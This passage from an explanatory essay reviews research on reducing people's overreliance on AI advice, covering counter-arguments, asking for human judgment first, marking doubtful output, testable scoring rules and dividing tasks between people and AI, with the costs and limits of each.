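One remedy is to show arguments both for and against the AI's answer. Si and colleagues found that this reduced overreliance, but people still did no better than with a search engine. Bansal and colleagues showed the counter-argument only when the AI's confidence was below a threshold, about 89% for the reviews. People then agreed with the AI less often when it was unsure, as intended, but their final accuracy didn't improve significantly. Someone who doubts an answer still has to find the right one. Palod and colleagues' two-sided arguments did somewhat better, though on a small sample, but they give people twice as much to read.

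Another approach is to ask for the person's own judgment before showing the AI's. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did this, people who saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several such designs in 2021, including one that made people wait for the AI's answer. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions but also fewer right ones, and they performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Companies that compete for users therefore have little reason to adopt those designs.

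Asking people for a judgment first also takes time. Suppose it adds 30 seconds per output and reduces the wrong outputs accepted in the first example from 14 to 9. For 100 outputs, that is 50 minutes, or ten minutes for each extra error caught. This is clearly worthwhile if the errors are overdoses, but not if they are bad film recommendations. If people also reject four more right outputs, as Buçinca and colleagues' results suggest they might, most of the gain in accuracy could disappear.

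Marking the doubtful part of an answer takes people much less effort, because they only need to check that part closely. The two clearest successes in this literature, the blue path through the maze and the note about the odd apartment, both worked this way. But in both cases the researchers already knew what to mark. A real system would have to estimate this, and the available estimates tend to miss errors that a model makes consistently. People might also trust an unmarked error more than if nothing were marked.

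Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, argue that people need something they can test rather than something to read. Their example is a clinic that adds up points to decide which patients with chest pain should see a cardiologist the same day. Patients get 1 point for an abnormal heart trace, 1 for a raised blood marker and 0.5 for being over 65, and the threshold is 2. A nurse can change the blood result and watch the total go from 1.5 to 2.5, but a chatbot asked what would change its advice replies that it depends on the overall picture. The example is invented, and the paper reports no experiment. Predicting the score is also different from knowing whether the patient needs a cardiologist. The people who saw the apartment formula could predict its output without knowing whether it was right.

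A more drastic change is to give people and AI different parts of a task, rather than asking people to review complete answers. In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results in studies that did this, even when compared with the better of the two working alone. The link is again only a correlation. This approach has had little testing with older systems, since only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned the parts in advance.
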